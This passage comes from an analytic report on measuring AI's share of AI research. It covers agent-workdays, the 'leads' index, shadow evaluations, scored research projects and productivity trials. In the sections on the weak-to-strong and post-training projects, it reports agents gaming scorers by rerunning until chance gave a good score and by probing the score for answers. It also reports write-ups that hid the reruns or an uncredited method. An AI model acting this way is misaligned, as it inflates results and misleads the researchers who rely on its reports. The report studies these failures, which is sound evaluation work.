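Some of the additional work is useful but would not have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that people would otherwise have left undone, so it didn't save anyone four years. Such work raises AI's share of the total without making anyone less busy. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog rejects "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

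Engineers who no longer write code still have to direct the agents and review their work. Anthropic has also handed part of the review to an AI tool, which now reads every proposed change before the company merges it. Anthropic ran the tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. People would still have had to find the rest. Measuring whether review is taking up the hours that coding used to take requires time records, because counts of code don't show how people spend their time.

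### Tasks that agents finish without help

The share of tasks that agents complete without correction is a better measure of human input. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. In one open-ended session, tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the system. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally take two to three days.

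Another instance of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded, so it may have missed the same mistakes as the agent. A user who made no corrections also might not have looked closely. A session is only part of a project, so a researcher may need many successful sessions, and a lot of thinking between them, to reach one result.

OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person. In October, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), The Rundown AI's summary of the company's November report. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. In OpenAI's September report, over half of the successes on these longer tasks involved at least one human intervention.

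The agents may have improved less than these rates suggest, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If the agents succeed at the remaining quarter of the coding tasks and researchers delegate equal numbers of both types, the overall success rate is 52 percent. If researchers instead delegate four checks for every coding task, the rate rises to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would allow a fair comparison over time.

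Scientists outside the AI companies appear to stay closely involved too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The other two thirds of requests don't show that AI was running experiments by itself, because reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use.

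### Agent-workdays

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in *Fortune*, described the ratio as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but the figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, spread over many agents at once.

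Running time can go up without any more research getting done. If ten agents each spend an hour on the same bug and one of them fixes it, they use ten agent-hours. A faster model could fix it in ten minutes and lower the number of agent-hours. The ratio also depends on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI's definition includes staff who build infrastructure or manage projects, and a narrower one would have given a higher ratio.

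By October the figure had risen elevenfold to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, The Rundown AI reports. The median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's customer prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, which is a rough starting point for estimating a capital share, although customer prices differ from OpenAI's own costs. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

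People at OpenAI still complained about the agents' research judgement. When interviewees discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to humans, but they said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, AI has begun to help come up with research ideas, a part of the research cycle that running time hardly reflects.

### The share of research that AI leads

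In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates computing power. It includes an estimate for research and development as a whole. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's figure on 17 September. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

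Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad request under human supervision, which closely matches a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. In an example from the company, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, leaving an engineer only to supervise and decide whether to put it into use. The 26 percent therefore includes work that still takes some human time, and the remaining 74 percent includes work in which AI may help a great deal without leading.

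Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time, so it doesn't count small and large tasks equally. But the result depends on whether it uses the hours people worked before or after AI took the lead on a task. For example, a project might take people 100 hours, 40 of them on coding. Then Claude takes the lead on coding, and people spend only 4 hours on it. AI now leads 40 percent of the work by the old hours but only 4 hours out of 64, or about 6 percent, by the present ones, because the task loses weight as people spend less time on it. The old hours determine the possible speedup, but someone has to estimate them, and new tasks such as reading agents' logs have no old hours to estimate. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the index.

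Outsiders can rarely check such figures. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, while a company that sells AI agents also has a commercial reason to make them look capable. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR has already had extensive access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers can't redo the analysis. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

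### Human hours per finished experiment

A direct measure of human input is the number of hours people work divided by the number of results they get. For a team that runs small training experiments, an experiment counts as finished when its result is good enough to base a decision on. The figures below are invented and include attempts that the team abandoned.

| Human hours per finished experiment | Before automation | After automation |
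|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and designing the experiment | 12 | 10 |
| Writing code or instructing agents | 36 | 4 |
| Reviewing code | 4 | 8 |
| Running and monitoring | 14 | 2 |
| Reading the result and deciding what comes next | 10 | 10 |
| Abandoned attempts | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 40 |

Before automation, the team has 10 people who each work 160 hours a month. In those 1,600 hours, they finish 20 experiments. Automation then halves the human hours each experiment takes, and the company finds this such good value that it hires five more people. The team now finishes 60 experiments a month, but its total human hours have risen by 50 percent, to 2,400.

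People would seem to be becoming more important if we measured only headcount, but disappearing if we measured the share of code. If the agents run for 124 hours per experiment, the team could also report 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, the same as OpenAI. That ratio would be the same whether the company had kept its 10 people or dismissed half of them. Total human hours fall only if the number of experiments grows by a smaller factor than the human hours per experiment shrink, which here means less than doubling.

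Hours per result are more useful than total hours for judging a singularity claim, because the total depends on how much research the company wants to pay for. Hours per result also show where the next bottleneck is. Choosing, designing, reading results and deciding took people 22 of the 80 hours per experiment before automation and take 20 of the 40 afterwards. If AI took over everything else, people would still spend those 20 hours, so the same staff could at most double their output again unless AI also took over some of the research judgement.

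Many experiments don't lead to a better model, so it also helps to measure human hours per improvement. Suppose that 5 of the original 20 experiments led to a change that the company adopted, which works out to 320 human hours per improvement. If 10 of the 60 later experiments do so, the figure falls to 240 hours. But people tend to test weaker ideas when each experiment takes less of their time, and if only 6 of the 60 succeed, each improvement takes 400 hours. That is a quarter more than before, even though the human hours per experiment have halved. The comparison also requires improvements of similar size and difficulty, and later ones tend to be harder to find.

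The closest published figure to human hours per improvement again comes from OpenAI, which reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. If those people worked their usual hours, they spent less time on each experiment. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, and more chips allow more experiments even without agents. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, added sections on how researchers allocate their time and on the use of agents relative to labour costs. To calculate human hours per improvement, an assessor would also need the total hours worked and the number of changes that went into the next model.

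## Testing whether AI can carry out a research project by itself

Company records of working time and code come from teams in which people still make the important decisions, so they can't show how much AI could do without them. A more direct test is to give an AI agent a whole research project, let it work without help and judge the results.

Most tests of AI research ability are narrower than a full research project. The agent gets a number to improve, such as the training time of a small model, and a program that calculates the number after every attempt. It can keep each change that improves the score and discard the rest. If one change in 50 helps, an agent that tries 500 ends up with about ten improvements, even if it doesn't understand why they work. Researchers call this hill-climbing, and much of ordinary AI development consists of it.

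A research project also requires decisions that no program can score right away. Someone has to choose a question worth answering, decide what evidence would settle it, and give up a failing approach while there is still time to try another. An agent that makes these decisions badly can run hundreds of experiments correctly and learn very little. People now make most of these decisions, and the share of the work they still do limits how much faster research can go.

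Some developers have tested AI on whole research projects by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why an acceptance is weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a poor paper has a 10 percent chance of getting in, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance.

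### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and one of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's answer like a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings or remember them from training.

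They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first was about whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and adjust them by changing the model's internal weights. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate when new records differ from the old ones, and the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a difference makes the model less accurate but not when it is harmless.

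Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on Anthropic's models, plus up to $500 of chip time. It could use the web, start other agents to help, and send drafts to AI reviewers. It had five days to finish, which the researchers later extended to six.

David Africa of the AI Security Institute rejected the paper on personality, giving it 2 points out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto strongly rejected the paper on tables, giving it 1. But the agents had done the engineering by themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, the software that connected the model to its tools. Their success with the engineering surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

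The agents also began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but tested them badly. They used small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, treated a weak result as a refutation, and moved on to something less ambitious. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it then committed to arguing that no alarm of the intended kind could work. Nguyen called that inference "a huge leap".

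The agents' own AI reviewer rejected their drafts in more than a dozen rounds and found many of the faults that the human graders found later, but neither agent ever started over. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own Codex software. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

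The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. This probably didn't decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints and both papers broke the conference's page limit. The small number of projects is a bigger problem, because an agent that succeeds at three quarters of such projects would still fail two in a row about 6 percent of the time. The agents also had to hand in a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the logs.

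Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a November 2026 benchmark of the same name that gives agents 12 hours and powerful chips to work on machine learning challenges. The agents develop their own experiments and, as in the earlier test, their own metrics. All five models tested fell below the target.

### Projects with a score

Anthropic's project on weak models supervising strong ones, in which agents closed 97 percent of a gap and two researchers closed 23 percent, had a scoring program from the start. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the set-up. A small model judges which of two chatbot answers is better and makes many mistakes. A larger model then learns from these judgements. The score is

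(result − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

For example, if the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75 percent scores 0.75 because it closes three quarters of the gap. The task stands in for a future in which people supervise systems smarter than themselves.

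Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and cost about $18,000. Each training run took less than two hours, and the agents shared their findings in a forum. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and did worse, so people contributed more than the problem and the scoring rules.

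The comparison with people is uneven. The two researchers spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the agents started with the code for these methods. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The costs may have been closer, because $18,000 would also pay for 112 hours at about $160 an hour.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the model that happened to score best. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't foreseen these tricks, and stricter limits on submissions mostly failed to stop them. A score of 0.97 may therefore overstate how good the methods are. But the best method also worked on mathematics and programming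 problems, which the agents hadn't used to develop it. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

In the trial on Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested a method that had scored 0.78 rather than the overall winner, and they tried only one simple way of getting judgements out of the larger model. The trial therefore shows that a good score on small models doesn't guarantee a useful method for large ones, but it is only weak evidence that the agents' best ideas would fail.

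In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up in which Claude looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for people. Claude also outscored 28 safety researchers who had up to eight hours. The best methods also worked on tests withheld from the agents, and on models more than four times as large as those used for development. This partly solves the earlier problem with transfer, though such models can still be far smaller than a company's leading product.

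Agents did much worse on another project with a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which models had to invent a new method for post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's behaviour and problem-solving. Epoch AI, which ran the evaluation, compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time.

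Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They reran nearly identical training many times so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented their methods as more original than they were. A research team would have to check every such result, which would use up part of the time the agents had saved.

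Two newer models became available before Epoch AI had finished its analysis. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments had negative results. Both had probably seen the paper in training, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have thought of the idea themselves. Even so, neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea is evidently not the only difficulty.

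These results may understate AI's ability. SDPO is a published success, and many human teams looking for a new training method that year will have found nothing as good, so an agent that fails to match it might still do as well as a typical team with the same budget. Kirgis and colleagues also say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the company's own staff may have access to a model that is better at research than the one outsiders can test.

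### What separates the successes from the failures

| Project | Scoring program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising a strong model with a weak one (Wen and colleagues) | Yes | Agents closed 97 percent of the gap, people 23 percent |
| Reducing deception (Anthropic) | Yes | Agents closed 85 percent of the gap, people 20 percent |
| Inventing a post-training method (Owen and Bye) | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, Fable 5 none |
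| Answering the questions of two unpublished papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | No | The original authors rejected both |

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that some people think recursive self-improvement is near because agents have succeeded on easily checked tasks. Kirgis and colleagues object that such tasks leave out the hardest part of research. Their explanation fits three of the four rows, but Epoch AI's project had a score and the agents still failed, so a score is not enough for success.

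Some of the difference comes from the standard of comparison. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with a week of tuning by two people, while Epoch AI compared its agents with the best idea in a published paper. The weak-supervision project also had more room for improvement, since the best human attempt had closed only 23 percent of the gap.

Agents also seem to do best when a new combination of known methods is enough. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect reported on a test in which several models competed on a hill-climbing task without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model called Luna from a fairly underspecified prompt, which OpenAI said saved its researchers several weeks. However,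 the aim was to produce a working model, and developers have post-trained many models before.

In two of the failures, the agents also apparently couldn't tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good idea. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a method that works, after a few bad results. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on reasonable hypotheses after small, badly designed experiments. An experienced researcher might see the same disappointing results and suspect a bug, a badly chosen setting or too little data. Wen and colleagues saw their agents sometimes manage this, running a small test of a hypothesis before committing to a full training run. But their runs took under two hours and scoring was unlimited, so an agent that dropped a good idea by mistake lost little and could soon come back to it.

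This suggests that frequent, easily obtained feedback matters more than just having a score, but four projects with different models, budgets and standards aren't enough to show it. Researchers could test this by giving several groups of agents the same question and varying only how often each group may use the scoring program.

### Whether research judgement is improving

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. At each one, the researcher had made a choice that sent the work in the wrong direction for a while. Various Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 percent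 of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64 percent.

The selection favours the model, because the sample includes only moments when the person's choice turned out badly. Suppose researchers choose well in 90 of 100 decisions and a model chooses well in only 60. Anthropic's method would leave out the researchers' 90 good choices and keep their ten bad ones. If the model does as well on those ten decisions as on the rest, it would make about six good choices and win most of the comparisons, even though its judgement is worse overall. Anthropic itself says the test is not a like-for-like comparison.

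The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. The judge may also have favoured answers that resembled its own, and nobody tested whether the models' suggestions would have worked. Suggesting a good next step within a session is a smaller achievement than choosing the project or deciding well when to abandon it.

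Anthropic takes the trend as an early sign that research taste "might be just another AI capability", which models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Epoch AI's work includes a recent example of models quickly acquiring a skill they lacked. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models improve when they play a complex board game repeatedly. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that within five months, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were improving substantially over ten games. Learning from failed attempts is close to what the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked, though a board game has fixed rules and gives a clear result every time.

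Better judgement could also come from training. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations recognised poor research more reliably than the agents could repair it. If such a reviewer is accurate, developers could train agents to do research that it scores highly. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. Another AI reviewer, from Stanford, recommended accepting both papers.

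Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may need diversity more than taste, because at $22 an hour they can pursue many directions and keep whatever works. This is plausible when each attempt is cheap and a score shows which one worked best, but less so for a training run that occupies a large part of a company's chips. Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if people had to keep setting the direction, since they could spend nearly all their time on it. That is true, but the work left to people would limit the speedup.

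Results suggest that AI is getting better at everyday research work, but they don't yet show that it can replace a researcher. In an earlier trial, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported average scores of 65 percent for the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks such as planning research projects. The graders applied the standards they use for human work. The two trials are not directly comparable because the later one covered a wider range of tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees.

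The reply to the argument about judgement has some support from short tasks but none yet from whole projects. The agents that failed the shadow evaluations ran on models that are no longer the strongest, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer ones. Writing for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

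### What a sound test requires

The questions have to be new to the model. Epoch AI's task lost much of its value as a test of invention within months, when models came out whose training data probably included the answer. A lasting test therefore needs a steady supply of unpublished research. It also helps to search the transcripts for signs of prior knowledge, as Epoch AI did when it found Astra looking for "SDPO". The agents also need to choose their own questions at least some of the time. People picked the problem in all four projects in the table, so the results show very little about whether AI can decide what is worth studying.

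Graders should know the subject well enough to detect a result that is wrong, unoriginal or useless, and they should examine the experiments as well as the write-up. The researchers who wrote an unpublished paper have this knowledge, but they also have a stake in their own answer. Organisers could reduce this bias by adding independent experts and mixing in reports by human teams, without telling the graders who produced each report. Some of the human reports should be good, to test whether graders can recognise good work as well as reject bad work.

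A human team should then work on the same question with the same budget. None of the projects above did this. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days for questions on which people had spent months, Wen and colleagues gave agents seven times as many working hours as people, and Epoch AI used a human success as its standard. A budget can be measured in money, chip time or days, and the choice may change whether the agent or the human team does better. For predicting whether companies will replace researchers, money is the most relevant measure, provided the total includes the wages of everyone who sets up the agents and checks their work.

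The test also needs many more projects. Even if an agent fails every project, evaluators need 29 of them to rule out a success rate above 10 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence. Running that many is expensive when each project takes days and an expert has to grade it.

Finally, the organisers should record every human intervention, how long it took and what it changed. Kirgis and colleagues report that they fixed the bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a rewrite because the papers were unreadable. A supervisor might do the last two for a junior researcher, and the record lets readers decide whether they count as help. It should also cover what people supplied before the start, such as the vague directions that kept Anthropic's agents from converging on similar work. Abandoned runs should be included too, because if a company starts ten projects and reports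 only the best one, a person has chosen which line of research was worth keeping.

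## Measuring how much faster researchers work with AI

An AI that can't carry out a research project alone can still speed up human researchers. It is hard to tell by how much, partly because people use "speed-up" for three different quantities.

### Three meanings of "speed-up"

One measure is the time saved on a given task. If the code for an experiment used to take four hours to write and now takes one, coding has become four times faster.

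Another is total output per researcher, which also depends on the rest of the job. Suppose coding was half of the work, AI makes it four times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. What used to be a day's work now takes half a day for the other tasks and an eighth of a day for the coding, so the researcher gets

1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6

times as much done. This figure is the researcher's uplift.

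The last is the speed of the whole research programme, meaning how fast the company's models improve. This also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster. Under a rough formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 1.6 makes models improve about 1.2 times as fast. A company in this position could truthfully report a speed-up of 4, 1.6 or 1.2.

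The figure of 1.6 assumes that every result still takes the same mix of coding and other work, but researchers do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic seems to be almost four times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to the research, the academic's work is worth little more than before. METR therefore distinguishes gains in speed from gains in value. Gains in value are more relevant to whether a singularity is starting, but people find them harder to estimate.

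### Trials in which chance decides who may use AI

The most reliable way to measure time savings is a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes one run for METR with 16 programmers who maintain large public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, each about two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, nobody could appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into pieces.

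The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. They thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

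The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the programmers used tools from early 2025, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. More than half had never used Cursor before. They also knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to contribute. Their misjudgment of how AI affected their speed is more relevant today, because most later figures depend on people's own estimates.

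METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed up the work. Tasks took the original programmers 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers even the central estimates unreliable.

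The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI saves the most time on such tasks. Suppose AI makes half of a programmer's tasks ten times faster and has no effect on the rest. The programmer works 1.8 times faster overall, but if they submit only tasks from the other half, the trial will show no speed-up.

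METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some programmers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the trial found, but can't say by how much. The problem gets worse as AI improves, since the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out.

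An easier method is to examine records of people's work with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a test with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people had spent. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it covers only tasks on which people chose to use AI, and it can record a large saving even when nobody needed the work, such as an unnecessary website.

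### Asking the staff

AI companies mostly measure how much AI speeds up research by asking their employees. In one survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. In a later survey, in March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, and the median estimate was that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI.

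The question covered the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most websites that nobody needed. But respondents still had to imagine working without AI, and many had not worked that way for a long time. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases and METR had found that programmers can overestimate their gains. If Anthropic's staff overestimated as much as the programmers in the 2025 trial, their real gain was about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, since Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI but may also want to believe in their own product.

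People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, academics, founders and other technical workers. It asked how many times longer their work would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3. METR also asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2. Two of these three questions should have produced nearly the same number but didn't, so the answers are rough even when people are asked about value, which is the right thing to ask about.

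Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could view the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too sceptical.

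Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The question was about replacement rather than speed, but Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey on several grounds:

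- Sixteen people are a small sample.
- The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50 percent", which covers anything from impossible to nearly even odds.
- The survey's introduction said Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. A heading above the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Both could have nudged people toward a reassuring answer.
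- Five people gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic followed up only with those five. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but employees may find it harder to stand by an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

One of the five participants never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

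METR also objected to the question itself, because AI could make research much faster without replacing a researcher. For example, AI could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

### From uplift to overall progress

Redwood Research considers what would follow if Anthropic's fourfold figure were true. It takes the figure to mean that the company would be equally well off without AI if its employees did everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings. That would help more than hiring four times as many people, who would duplicate some of each other's work. It is also a much stronger claim than employees make when they say that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, since without AI they would have chosen different tasks.

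The essay then estimates how labour and computing power combine to improve algorithms:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If labour becomes four times faster and computing power stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

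A gain of that size should be noticeable within a company, and it would be close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this point. It guesses that the uplift is 1.55, and believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it nearer 1.5 than 4. Redwood Research holds these judgements with low confidence, but Anthropic's experience gives them some support. In the document released with Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that staff had credited the model with several major research contributions in its first weeks. When the company looked into these contributions, it found that they were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a person's idea.

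METR's Thomas Kwa reaches a higher figure from the eightfold growth in code per engineer at Anthropic. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of the model, uplift is the growth in code raised to the power of coding's share of working time:

8^0.5 = 2.83

This is much more than the 1.6 in the earlier example because researchers can change the mix of their work. If every result needed the same amount of code as before, the volume of code could at most double, however fast coding became. Eightfold growth therefore suggests that researchers find extra code worth having even without more of everything else.

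Kwa also varied how easily coding can substitute for other work, and the estimated uplift barely changed. If substitution is difficult, coding must have become about 23 times faster to explain the growth in code, and the time this frees for other work produces an uplift of 2.75. If substitution is easy, coding need only have become 4.8 times faster, researchers spend most of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.91. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the estimates fell to between about 2.3 and 2.7.

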